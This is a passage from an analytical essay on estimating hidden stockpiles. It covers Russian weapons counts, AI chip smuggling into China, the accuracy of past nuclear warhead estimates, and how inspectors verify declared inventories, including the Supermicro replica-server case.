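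Subtracting one number from the other gives about 18,000 drones in just under seven months, or roughly 2,650 a month. The correction for unseen numbers is small because there are so many wrecks. If analysts had read 300 serial numbers, the correction would add about 100 drones to 30,000.

Skipped numbers are a bigger worry, since they would make the count too high, and no Russian records are available to check it. But total production was higher than the series marked Ы suggests, because the same factory has used at least two other letters and a second factory in Izhevsk has its own.

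There is now less evidence about missiles. Missile Matters' *How Many Ballistic Missiles Is Russia Producing?* notes that Russia stopped reporting serial numbers on missile components in 2023. Its author relies instead on leaked orders and launch counts. Russia ordered 643 Iskander-M ballistic missiles for 2025 but fired no more than about 400 at Ukraine that year. The author doubts that the rest are in storage, because wreckage from earlier missiles showed that Russia fired them soon after making them.

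Production dates offer a way to test that. A missile that is six months old at launch suggests a reserve of about six months' output, if crews fire the oldest ones first. Euromaidan Press' *Production dates on downed Russian weapons* (2026) reports that Shahed drones reach their targets 5 to 15 days after leaving the factory, so Russia can have hardly any in reserve. But some of the Iskanders fired in mid-2026 were made in 2025, which suggests a stockpile of at least 180 to 250. Some of the missiles that Missile Matters could not account for may therefore be in storage.

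### Why the method does not transfer to chips

This method doesn't work for nuclear warheads because outsiders never get a sample of them. Chips look more promising. In a guide, Nvidia (2023) shows where to find the printed serial number on an H100 and states that all its graphics processors have one.

The serial numbers may not form a single sequence, though. For the Jetson Xavier NX, a small computing module, Nvidia specifies a serial number that combines a manufacturer code, the week, the year and a six-digit count of the units built that week. If its data-centre chips follow the same pattern, which neither document establishes, an analyst would need a separate estimate for each manufacturer in each week. Nine chips from one week with a highest number of 9,000 would imply 9,999 chips for that week but would not provide an estimate for the following week.

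Even a perfect sequence of serial numbers would not show how many chips are in China, because smuggled chips are numbered in the same series as chips sold legally elsewhere. Applying the formula to serial numbers read in a Chinese data centre would give an estimate of Nvidia's world production, which analysts can already estimate from its revenue.

Nor is there a random sample. Investigators traced chips in Russian weapons because Ukrainian soldiers collected the wreckage, and CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) points out that nobody in China has a similar reason to look. (CNAS is the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington.)

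### Overlap between two lists

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, tagging them, releasing them and then seeing how many tagged fish turn up in a second catch. This is capture–recapture, and it works for any two lists drawn from the same population:

total = (length of list A × length of list B) ÷ number on both lists

Suppose prosecutors know of 40 smuggled shipments and journalists know of 30, with 12 on both lists. The prosecutors have found 12 of the journalists' 30, or 40%. If they have also found 40% of all shipments, there were 100 in total. The two lists together name 58, so 42 remain undiscovered.

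The formula assumes that the two lists are independent. Suppose the journalists get many of their stories from court papers, so that 24 shipments appear on both lists. The formula then gives 40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50 shipments, only four more than the lists already name, although the true number is still 100. The estimate is also too low when large shipments are easier for everyone to find. It is too high if prosecutors concentrate on American sellers and journalists on Chinese buyers. With only four shipments in common, the estimate would be 300.

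The published evidence on chip smuggling fails this test badly. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists 12 cases of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and six cases, with quantities, of chips on sale in China. Five cases are on both lists because the same evidence described both the supply and the sale. With that overlap, the formula gives about 14 cases in all, which would mean that almost none had escaped notice. Epoch AI does not use the formula, and says it can't tell how far the remaining resale case, more than $1 billion of chips that the Financial Times reported in 2025, overlaps with the largest case on the other list.

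Serial numbers would at least solve the problem of matching, though no outside team has the access to sample them in Chinese data centres. Suppose two teams each read the serial numbers of a random sample of one kind of chip there, one team sampling 500 chips and the other 400. If two chips appeared in both samples, the estimate would be 100,000 chips of that kind in China. The estimate would be very rough with so few matches, because one match would have given 200,000 and three about 67,000.

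### Dividing by a detection rate

The remaining method is the simplest. If investigators find one case in four, the true total is four times what they have found:

total = observed amount ÷ detection rate

Epoch AI uses this method for half of its estimate. Its 12 cases, drawn from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025, total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two account for almost 90% of the capacity: servers that US prosecutors accuse employees of the manufacturer Supermicro of diverting (141,000 H100e) and chips apparently missing from Megaspeed's data centres (111,000 H100e). Small cases hardly affect the total. The 50 shipments that C4ADS found later would add fewer than 500 chips, assuming a price of $30,000 per chip.

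Most of the allegations have not been proved in court, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers arrived, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips. The middle of each range gives about 106,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) for Supermicro and 55,000 for Megaspeed, and the other ten cases bring the total to 191,000. Epoch AI then multiplies this total by a factor with a median of 80% to account for inaccurate reporting, which reduces it to 153,000.

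Epoch AI then divides by a detection rate with a median of about 25%. The table shows how much depends on that choice.

| Detection rate | Total if every alleged chip arrived | Total after the discounts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.82 million H100e | 1.53 million H100e |
| 25% | 1.13 million | 612,000 |
| 50% | 564,000 | 306,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 255,000 |
| 80% | 353,000 | 191,000 |

Epoch AI runs a Monte Carlo simulation instead of using midpoints. The simulation draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the total and repeats this many times. The median is about 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. The last column of the table covers nearly the same range, so uncertainty about the detection rate alone can produce almost the whole interval.

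Epoch AI's main text gives a 90% range of 10% to 80% for that rate, but a note gives 10% to 60%. Lowering the upper limit from 80% to 60% raises the smallest total in the table by a third.

### Counting sellers

Epoch AI bases the other half of its estimate on vendors in China, where selling these chips is not illegal and vendors have to be visible enough to attract customers. It multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells.

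For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 vendors, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. In the middle of these ranges, 75 vendors selling 1,600 chips each would have sold 120,000. At the extremes, 38 vendors selling 204 each would have sold fewer than 8,000, and 150 selling 12,000 each would have sold 1.8 million. Some buyers arrange their own imports, so Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through vendors, which raises the middle estimate to about 146,000.

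The range for the number of vendors in 2025 is even wider, from 20 to 200, because journalists published fewer counts. Epoch AI also allows for much larger sellers between April and July 2025. The United States restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, in April, and one vendor reportedly sold almost $400 million of smuggled chips in the following months.

This approach gives a median of about 700,000 H100e for both years together, with a 90% interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI then repeatedly takes one simulated total from each half and averages the two, giving more weight to the diversion cases. The result is 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

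The blend is closer to 700,000, even though the lower estimate has more weight, because both estimates have a long upper tail. Suppose two methods each give 200,000, 500,000 or 2 million with equal probability, so that both have a median of 500,000. Averaging one draw from each gives nine equally likely results, with a median of 1.1 million, because five of the nine include a draw of 2 million and are therefore above 1 million.

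Averaging also narrows the interval, because a high draw from one method is often averaged with a low draw from the other. This narrowing is justified only if the two methods make unrelated errors, but five cases contributed evidence to both. Choosing one of the two estimates at random on each draw would have given a wider interval and a median between 530,000 and 700,000. The central figure would not change much, but the lower limit of 290,000 looks more certain than the evidence supports.

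### Three estimates with common roots

Two other groups have published estimates. The table gives medians, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Study | Chips smuggled in 2024 | Chips smuggled in 2025 | Total capacity by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | about 140,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | not covered | not covered |
| ChinaTalk | uses CNAS's estimate | 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) | 452,000 H100e (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
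| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) | 660,000 H100e (290,000 to 1.6 million) |

CNAS modelled two smuggling routes. In one, many small vendors use shell companies to buy chips. In the other, between one and ten front companies pose as cloud providers in South and South-East Asia, order 10,000 to 100,000 chips each, and send on 40% to 99% of them. The researchers gave a 75% chance that only the vendor route was in large-scale use, a 20% chance that both were, and a 5% chance that the framework was wrong. In 2023 the same researchers had put the chance of more than 12,500 chips being smuggled in 2024 at only 50%, even assuming a concerted effort, but their later median estimate is 11 times that number.

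ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* takes CNAS's figure for 2024 and adds its own simulation for 2025. Its total is lower than Epoch AI's, partly because Epoch AI thinks about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell generation. The two also convert CNAS's 140,000 chips differently. ChinaTalk counts them as 140,000 H100e, while Epoch AI counts them as only 103,000 because CNAS had assumed that many were A100s, an older chip with about a third of the H100's capacity.

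The three medians are fairly close, but they are not independent measurements. All depend on CNAS's assumptions about vendors, which come from a handful of press reports in the summer of 2024. The Wall Street Journal found about 70 sellers and spoke to 25 of them. CNAS assumed that the true number could be half or double that, and based its sales volumes on orders journalists had described. ChinaTalk uses these inputs through the 2024 figure, and Epoch AI uses them in its count of sellers. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI also rely on the Financial Times report and the Supermicro case for 2025. If the Journal's reporters missed most of the sellers, all three estimates are too low.

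CNAS collected one set of data itself by searching three Chinese websites, where it found 132 listings for restricted chips. According to CNAS, the stock sellers claimed to have implies about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. But some listings may be fake, and the largest deals probably never appear online, so this evidence supports little more than the order of magnitude.

### Why nobody has measured the detection rate

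To measure a detection rate, an analyst has to know the total number of cases, including undetected ones, which is the number the method is supposed to estimate. Epoch AI therefore borrowed detection rates it cites for other crimes, mainly tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It argues that these are better comparisons than drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender often exposes earlier deals. This is plausible, but an analyst who preferred the drug comparison could defend a rate of 10% on the same evidence, which would more than double the estimated total.

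Using a single detection rate also ignores differences between cases. Suppose investigators find 80% of the volume in very large schemes and 10% of the rest. Before any discounts, the two largest cases would then imply 315,000 H100e, and the 30,000 H100e in the other cases would imply another 300,000. Almost half the estimated smuggling would come from cases that make up about a tenth of the volume in the database. The detection rate also rises with time because an indictment can come long after the shipments, and some schemes from 2025 may still be under investigation.

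The total amount smuggled remains uncertain even after new discoveries. ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro case became public, but a newly exposed scheme may be part of the smuggling that an analyst had already assumed was hidden. If the analyst keeps assuming that 25% of smuggling is detected, a new case of 100,000 H100e adds 400,000 to the estimated total. An analyst who concludes that investigators have improved will raise the detection rate instead and leave the total unchanged.

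A regulator could measure its detection rate for smuggling by tracing a random sample of exported servers. If 50 of 1,000 turned out to have gone to China illegally, and investigators had already known about ten of those, the detection rate would be about 20%. The US Commerce Department would need many more people to do this. By CNAS's count in 2025, it had six export control officers for all of East, South and South-East Asia.

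## Judging how far an estimate can be trusted

The published estimates of chip smuggling are fairly close together, but they share inputs, so their agreement is weak evidence. Many estimates of hidden stockpiles have the same problem. Before acting on an estimate, a government should find out where the inputs came from, whether a method with different inputs gives a similar answer, and how accurate the method was in past cases where the true figure later became known.

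Averaging estimates improves accuracy less when they share inputs. Suppose two estimates each have a typical error of 30% from their own methods and another 30% from a source they both use. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so each estimate is typically off by about 42%. Averaging the two cuts the first error to 21% but leaves the second unchanged, so the average is still typically off by about 37%. Even the average of a hundred such estimates would typically be off by about 30%, the same as the average of just two estimates whose 42% errors were independent.

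### The record of nuclear estimates

In the late 1950s many Americans feared a "missile gap", in which the Soviet Union would have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles than the United States. A 1959 US estimate projected 35 Soviet missiles on launchers in mid-1960 and 140 to 200 in mid-1961, according to a declassified history released by the US Department of Defense. In April 1960 a group from several agencies concluded that the only operational site was Tyuratam, the Soviet test range. According to a later estimate, published by the US State Department, the Soviet Union had deployed its first-generation missile on four launchers at one complex. If those four were the whole force in mid-1961, the projection for that date was 35 to 50 times the actual number.

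The CIA's *Closing the Missile Gap* (1975) treats the estimates of late 1959 as a turning point because they gave a realistic date for the first deployments and tied the number of missiles to the number of launchers. They were much less accurate about the size of the force, which analysts had to forecast. According to the US State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, the Soviet Union had probably decided to build only a few of its cumbersome first missiles while it developed a smaller one.

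Information from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for the West, contradicted the estimate but did not change it immediately. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, this was because the information clashed with expectations and analysts were not yet sure he was reliable. In September 1961 they cut the number to between 10 and 25, which was still too high. Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, credits spy satellites with settling the question. The first successful mission, in August 1960, narrowed the uncertainty, and one in late 1961 proved that no missile fields were hidden in Siberia.

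The next big error was an underestimate. In 1993 Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's atomic energy minister, disclosed that the Soviet arsenal had peaked at 45,000 warheads in 1986. That was 12,000 more than outsiders had generally believed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arsenal Was Larger Than U.S. Thought*, so the accepted figure had been about 27% too low. Mikhailov also put the stock of highly enriched uranium at more than twice the usual estimate. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Reported Phasing Out Older Warheads* gave a 1989 estimate of about 33,000 warheads from the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American group. That estimate was for three years after the peak, but nothing in it suggested that the accepted number was too low. By then satellites could count launchers well, but not warheads in storage. Nobody verified Mikhailov's figure, so the exact size of the error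 is uncertain.

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) estimated the US stockpile much more accurately. In early 2009 its analysts estimated about 5,200 warheads. In May 2010 the US government declared that it had held 5,113 in September 2009.

| What analysts estimated | Estimate | Later figure | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet intercontinental missiles in mid-1961 | 140–200 | about 4 launchers | 35 to 50 times too high |
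| Soviet warheads at the 1986 peak | about 33,000 | 45,000 | 27% too low |
| US warheads in 2009 | about 5,200 | 5,113 | 2% too high |

The American case was the easiest of the three because the United States had already published a lot about its forces. Kristensen and colleagues are less confident in their figures for Russia than in those for the United States, Britain and France, and less confident still in those for China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, so their method produced its best result where governments need it least. The nearest equivalent test for AI chips comes from Nvidia's disclosure of its shipments. Epoch AI's estimates differed from the disclosed figures by 8% for one generation of chips and 15% for the next. No Chinese producer has disclosed figures that would allow a similar test.

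### Russia's arsenal in March 2026

On 17 March 2026 Admiral Richard Correll, head of US Strategic Command, told Congress that Russia had about 4,600 nuclear warheads: 2,600 for strategic (long-range) forces and up to 2,000 for non-strategic (shorter-range) ones. The command had never disclosed an internal estimate of Russia's force until then, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*.

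In May the FAS team published its own total of 4,400. The two totals differ by only 4%, but they are not independent. Kristensen and colleagues write that they could match Correll's strategic figure, but that the total "necessitated a revision" of their non-strategic one. They moved it back towards the 1,816 that Kristensen, Korda and Johns (2023) had estimated in *Nuclear Notebook*.

| Estimate | Strategic | Non-strategic | Total |
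|---|---|---|---|
| FAS, 2023 | 2,673 | 1,816 | 4,489 |
| FAS, 2025 | 2,832 | 1,477 | 4,309 |
| Strategic Command, March 2026 | 2,600 | up to 2,000 | about 4,600 |
| FAS, May 2026 | 2,606 | 1,794 | 4,400 |

A fair comparison uses the 2025 figures, the last that FAS published before Correll's statement. The FAS total was 6% below Correll's. By Correll's count, the strategic estimate was 9% too high and the non-strategic estimate was up to 26% too low. These errors partly offset each other, so the total looked more accurate than either part.

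The team's detailed tables, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear forces, 2025* (2025) and *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026), break down the 317 extra non-strategic warheads by weapon. Shorter-range aircraft rose from 289 to 292, but the warheads assigned to them rose from 333 to 488. Iskander missile launchers rose from 150 to 156, and their warheads from 75 to 130. Only 72 of the extra warheads were for a weapon missing from the 2025 table, the new Oreshnik missile. Most of the increase therefore came from assigning more warheads to launchers the team had already counted, and satellite images can't check those assignments.

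The strategic match also calls for some caution. The team's strategic figure fell by 226 between the two editions, mainly because the team now counts three warheads instead of four on each of 204 Yars missiles. With four, the new figure would have been 2,810, or 8% above Correll's. The change was reasonable, since the team had already noted in its 2025 table that Russia was probably deploying only three on each missile. If the team made the change before hearing Correll's number, the match is good evidence for both figures. If it made the change afterwards, its strategic figure may also be partly based on Correll's.

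Correll's total may be high. US intelligence has for years estimated that Russia has 1,000 to 2,000 non-strategic warheads. Adding that range to 2,600 gives a total of 3,600 to 4,600. Correll's total is at the top of this range, while the old FAS total of 4,309 is well within it. According to a note to the 2025 table, the US estimate includes retired warheads, which FAS counts separately.

Kristensen and colleagues themselves warn that most public information about Russian warhead numbers comes from the US military, which tends to favour worst-case estimates. In 2020 Strategic Command predicted a significant increase in Russia's non-strategic weapons, which has not happened so far.

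They also warn that governments and private analysts cite one another, sometimes without readers noticing, until a number seems better supported than it is. For example, SIPRI's yearbook describes Correll's numbers as in "general accordance" with its own earlier estimates, but Kristensen and Korda, who wrote that chapter, also lead the FAS team. In the same month as the new FAS estimate, ExchangeMonitor's *Russia maintains largest nuclear weapons stockpile, report says* (2026) covered a report that took its warhead estimates from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, where the FAS team publishes. There are only two sources behind these similar totals, FAS and Strategic Command, and they have not been fully separate since the revision, but a reader who found the totals in all these places might count four or five.

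### Two routes to 2.8 million

In April 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk published two estimates of the computing power available to China. Aqib Zakaria added up the supply of chips, and Nick Corvino worked backwards from what Chinese users and developers do with them. Both arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. ChinaTalk says Zakaria and Corvino did not share their numbers until they had finished.

The supply estimate has four parts:

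| Source of chips | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Abroad, used remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The first three parts come to about 1.8 million H100e inside China. Huawei's chips account for roughly 700,000 H100e of the domestic total, and ChinaTalk takes that number, along with most of its count of legal purchases, from Epoch AI. Agreement between this estimate and Epoch AI's would therefore do little to confirm either one. The two least certain parts, smuggling and remote use, make up just over half the total.

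Corvino's calculation starts with inference, the work of running finished models for users. It would keep an estimated 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. Corvino assumes that chips installed for inference are busy 55% of the time, adds 128,000 H100e for training, and then assumes that only 20% of China's whole fleet is in use:

(237,000 ÷ 0.55 + 128,000) ÷ 0.20 = about 2.8 million H100e

Corvino's inputs are mostly different from Zakaria's. For training, Corvino starts with the computing time that the Chinese developer DeepSeek disclosed for one model. For business use, Corvino relies mainly on OpenAI's data on its American customers, scaled down for China. Judged by their inputs, the two estimates are more independent of each other than the smuggling studies are.

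The trouble is the last step, which assumes that the result is 20% of the total and so multiplies it by five. The evidence about workloads supports only about 560,000 H100e, and the other 2.2 million comes from the assumption. Corvino took the 20% from conversations and from the range that other people commonly propose. At 10% the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million.

The 20% also seems to be applied to the wrong number. Corvino defines it as the share of all the chips China has ever bought that are doing anything at a given moment. The number to divide should then be the chips that are busy at a given moment. Inference accounts for 237,000. Training takes 298 million H100e-hours a year, which is an average of 34,000 over the 8,760 hours in a year:

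(237,000 + 34,000) ÷ 0.20 = about 1.4 million H100e

That is half the published total. Corvino's version allows for idle chips twice, first with the 55% (and a similar allowance for training) and again with the 20%.

The two totals may also measure different things. Zakaria's includes about a million H100e that Chinese companies use abroad, many of them rented. If Corvino's total covers chips that China has bought, it should be compared with a figure closer to the 1.8 million inside the country.

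Even two sound estimates should rarely agree this closely. If both had the margin of error that Zakaria gives, they would typically differ by about a third and come within 2% of each other only about one time in 25. Corvino acknowledges that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. However, ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* describes the two as converging on "roughly 2.5 to 2.8 million", a much narrower range than either estimate supports.

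A reader commenting on ChinaTalk points out another difficulty. Chinese officials report that the country's AI models processed 140 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day in March 2026, up from 100 trillion at the end of 2025 (Fujian government, 2026). Corvino assumes that one H100e handles about 0.8 million tokens an hour. At that rate, 140 trillion tokens a day would need 7.3 million H100e running constantly, more than twice the estimated fleet. Corvino's 237,000 could handle fewer than 5 trillion. Either chips process most of this traffic much faster than Corvino assumes, perhaps because the official count includes text that models read as well as text they write, or the estimate of inference is far too low.

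### China's official figure

China publishes a total of its own. On 23 March 2026 Liu Liehong, the head of the National Data Administration, spoke at the China Development Forum, as Trivium China's *Liu Liehong talks up China's AI surge* (2026) records. Another ChinaTalk reader pointed to the speech for its claim that China's AI computing power had reached 1,590,000 petaFLOPS by the end of 2025. One petaFLOPS is 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the total is 1.59 × 10²¹. An H100 performs about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 8-bit precision and half as many at 16-bit:

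at 8 bits: 1.59 × 10²¹ ÷ 1.98 × 10¹⁵ = about 0.8 million H100e

at 16 bits: 1.59 × 10²¹ ÷ 0.99 × 10¹⁵ = about 1.6 million H100e

The first answer is less than half of Zakaria's 1.8 million for chips inside China, and might suggest that officials had left out a million H100e. The second, 1.6 million, is 12% lower than Zakaria's figure. CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), an English summary from a Chinese trade-promotion body, gives the total without the precision, so its readers could not tell which answer to use. Gao (2026), in *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二*, quotes the figure from the administration's full report, published on 8 June, as 16-bit, so 1.6 million is right. It is comparable with Zakaria's total, which uses 8-bit speeds, because most AI chips, like the H100, run about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16.

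The official figure is a better check than Corvino's estimate because Chinese officials have no need to rely on Epoch AI's sales models. But it is unclear whether the official figure includes smuggled chips. Excluding them lowers Zakaria's figure for China to about 1.36 million, which puts the official figure 18% above it instead of 12% below. Both differences are well within the margin of error, so the official figure supports the rough size of China's domestic fleet but can't be used to estimate how much of it was smuggled.

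The growth of the official total is harder to believe. *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top* (Gu, 2025) reports 788,000 petaFLOPS at the end of June 2025, so the total doubled in the six months to December. At 16 bits, the increase is about 0.8 million H100e, roughly equal to Huawei's estimated output plus ChinaTalk's estimate of smuggling for the whole of 2025. The June figure came from the industry ministry and the December one from the National Data Administration, so part of the increase may reflect a change in what officials count.

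By the end of March 2026 the total had reached 1.88 million petaFLOPS, or about 1.9 million H100e, according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster. Zhang (2026) reports 1.882 million from China's planning agency for the same date, which is probably the same count. A national monitoring platform had connected about 72% of this capacity, so officials presumably rely on other reports for the rest. The official figure covers only computing power inside China, so it can't be used to check the largest part of Zakaria's estimate, the million or so H100e that Chinese companies use abroad.

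## Checking a declared inventory on site and from a distance

To check a declaration on site, inspectors need a list of individual items and the location of each one, but China's official figure is only a total. US, Soviet and IAEA inspectors worked from such lists for decades, and most proposals for inspecting AI chips borrow parts of their procedure.

### From a list to a verified inventory

Under New START, the US and Russian databases listed the missiles, launchers and heavy bombers that the treaty covered, base by base. The IAEA receives a similar document, the physical inventory listing, from each nuclear facility. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes this listing as a record of the type, quantity, form and exact location of all nuclear material on the site, with any changes since the last report.

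Inspectors then carry out a baseline inspection, the first check of the whole list. The 1987 INF Treaty, which abolished US and Soviet intermediate-range ground-launched missiles, scheduled visits to the declared sites between 30 and 90 days after it took effect. New START had no separate baseline round because the two sides had already inspected each other's forces for 15 years under the earlier START treaty.

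Each item also needs a unique identifier, or an owner could show the same missile at two bases. New START missiles and bombers carried individual codes, which inspectors could compare with the database. The codes also made notifications more useful, because an owner had to report which missile it was when one moved to a repair plant. Each side also had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory. These notifications let the other side know where and when to point its satellites.

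Short-notice visits tested whether the list was up to date. Each country could make 18 a year, up to ten to bases with deployed weapons and up to eight to places with only non-deployed ones, such as storage sites and repair plants. Inspectors named the site only after they had landed in the country. At a missile base, the hosts said how many warheads each deployed missile carried, and the inspectors picked one missile to check. They counted its warheads, which were covered to hide their design. They had no right to count warheads in storage, which the treaty did not limit.

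Even at one missile per visit, inspections could expose large-scale cheating, though they would probably miss a handful of extra warheads. Suppose a country has 500 deployed missiles and secretly puts extra warheads on 50 of them. If inspectors check ten missiles a year at random, they have about a 65% chance of finding at least one overloaded missile in the first year and about a 96% chance within three years. With only five overloaded missiles, the chance falls to about 10% a year, but so few extra warheads would matter little between forces of this size.

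The two countries carried out 328 inspections, nearly all that their quotas allowed, before the pandemic stopped them in March 2020. The inspections never resumed, and for almost three years the countries kept exchanging databases without on-site visits to check them.

Seals and cameras monitor items between visits. After IAEA inspectors measure a container's contents, they can close it with a seal that is hard to replace unnoticed, then check the seal at the next visit instead of measuring again. This gives them continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where the item has been. If the record breaks, as it did for Iran's enriched uranium in 2025, the earlier measurement shows only what was there when it was taken.

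Inspectors can also monitor what leaves a factory. Under the INF and START treaties, American inspectors lived beside the Soviet (later Russian) missile factory at Votkinsk for about two decades and checked departing vehicles large enough to carry a missile. New START did not include this arrangement.

### How many items to check

Inspectors rarely have time to check everything, so they draw a random sample. Suppose a list has N entries, of which D are false because the items are missing, and an inspector checks n of them. Any one false entry has a chance of 1 − n/N of staying out of the sample. If D is small compared with N, the chance that all D stay out is about:

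β = (1 − n/N)^D

Solving for n gives the number of checks needed:

n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/D))

Here β is the chance of missing every false entry that the inspector is willing to accept, so the detection probability is 1 − β. For a list of 100,000 chips and a detection probability of 95%, β is 0.05 and the formula gives:

| Chips missing | Share of the list | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5% | about 60 |
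| 500 | 0.5% | about 600 |
| 50 | 0.05% | about 5,800 |
| 5 | 0.005% | about 45,000 |

A loss one-tenth the size takes about ten times as many checks, except at the bottom of the table. The number of checks depends much more on the share missing than on the length of the list. With a million chips and 5,000 missing, about 600 checks are still enough.

The IAEA plans its samples with the same formula. It sets D by dividing the amount of material that would cause alarm by the amount in each item. If a store has 400 containers with 2 kg of plutonium in each, a loss of 8 kg means four missing containers. To have a 90% chance of detecting the loss, inspectors must check 400 × (1 − 0.1^(1/4)), or about 175 containers. That is 44% of the store, compared with 0.6% of the chips in the second row of the table. The share is higher for plutonium because a bomb needs so little of it.

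The formula assumes that checking a false entry always detects it. If a check detects a false entry only 80% of the time, the inspector needs about 750 checks instead of 600, and if checks never detect false entries, no sample is large enough.

A sample drawn from the declared list also cannot include an item that the owner left off it. The 95% chance of detection therefore applies only to declared items that are missing.

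### Inspecting a data centre

No treaty yet gives inspectors the right to count AI chips, so all international plans for doing so are still proposals. Krawec suggests a hardware inventory report modelled on the IAEA's listing. Developers or data-centre operators would list their chips, other processors, server boards, memory, storage, networking equipment and cooling systems. They would send the report in confidence to a central authority, as states do with their nuclear declarations. Krawec rates the idea's feasibility as low because no international body has the power to demand such reports. This is less of an obstacle within one country, where the government could require them by law.

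As described, the report would cover hardware "in use" at a data centre and omit chips in a warehouse, although an owner could install those within months. A useful version would list every chip the company holds, with its serial number and whether it is running, in storage or broken.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international agreement to halt or limit AI development, proposes site visits to check declared inventories. MIRI's *Summary* of its work on verification describes inspectors counting chips, looking for tampering, auditing a site's security and installing cameras, perhaps under an arrangement like START's. MIRI argues that this could begin almost immediately with existing technology if governments agree to let the inspectors in.

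Counting the chips looks manageable. AI chips often come eight to a server, so 100,000 chips fill 12,500 servers. A thief or smuggler would probably take whole servers, in which case 500 missing chips would mean about 63 missing servers. The formula gives about 585 servers to check, which would take a pair of inspectors about 49 hours at five minutes per server. If someone had instead removed one chip from each of 500 servers, inspectors would need to open only about 75 servers, provided they examined all eight places in each.

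Seals would work less well on servers than on plutonium containers, because technicians have to open servers to replace failed parts. Cameras at the loading doors would interfere less with repairs. They would show equipment arriving and leaving, and inspectors could compare the footage with the owner's notifications, much as the Americans at Votkinsk compared departing vehicles with Russian declarations.

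MIRI recommends tracking chips rather than data centres, since many data centres don't train AI models and few companies make the chips. This could be done with a chip register, in which the manufacturer enters each serial number at the factory and every later owner records each sale, move or disposal. The register would also help show whether a declared inventory is complete, because any chip an owner left out would have a serial number that nobody had accounted for. Chips made before the register began would be missing from it, but at recent growth rates they would make up less than half of total capacity within a year. A register that covered only American designers would miss Huawei's chips.

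### The Supermicro replicas

A criminal case against people linked to the server maker Supermicro involved inspections of this kind. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarises the indictment, unsealed in March 2026. The indictment alleges that a company in South-East Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers from Supermicro in 2024 and 2025, claiming to be the final user, and that many of them went on to China. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth of servers were diverted in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

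Supermicro's compliance staff did check, but according to the indictment, the conspirators prepared thousands of non-working replica servers, labelled like the originals, to show auditors where the buyer supposedly kept the real ones. They displayed some at a warehouse for a company audit in August 2025 and later reused some of them for an inspection by the US Commerce Department.

The count failed because a label can be attached to any hardware, so a larger sample would not have helped. An auditor could have compared 600 labels, or all of them, with the sales records and found that every one matched. An inspector would have learned more by choosing a single server, switching it on and running a test to verify the identity of its chips than by reading every label in the building.

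The audit's second weakness was its lack of independence. Scannell (2026) reports in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion* that, according to the indictment, one auditor was away enjoying entertainment paid for by the buyer and received photographs and videos of the staged servers from one of the defendants. The evidence therefore came from the people under inspection. Even a diligent auditor would have been working for a company that stood to lose a very large customer by finding a problem.

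The Commerce Department had no such stake, but according to the indictment, people prepared the warehouse before the department's inspectors came, so somebody evidently knew a visit was due. Under New START, inspectors named the site only after they arrived in the country, a rule that would have left less time to prepare.

One of the three defendants, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026. Supermicro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, and the third man has not appeared in court (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Supermicro is not a defendant and denies that its current leaders knew of the scheme.

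Chip makers also inspect their customers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Nvidia had "counted every one" of its chips at Megaspeed, the Singapore company under US and Singaporean investigation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia may well have counted carefully, but because it sold the chips, its count carries less weight than an independent inspector's.

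### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip can also help to prove where it is over the internet. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key built into it and sends it back. The signature shows which chip replied, and the delay limits how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

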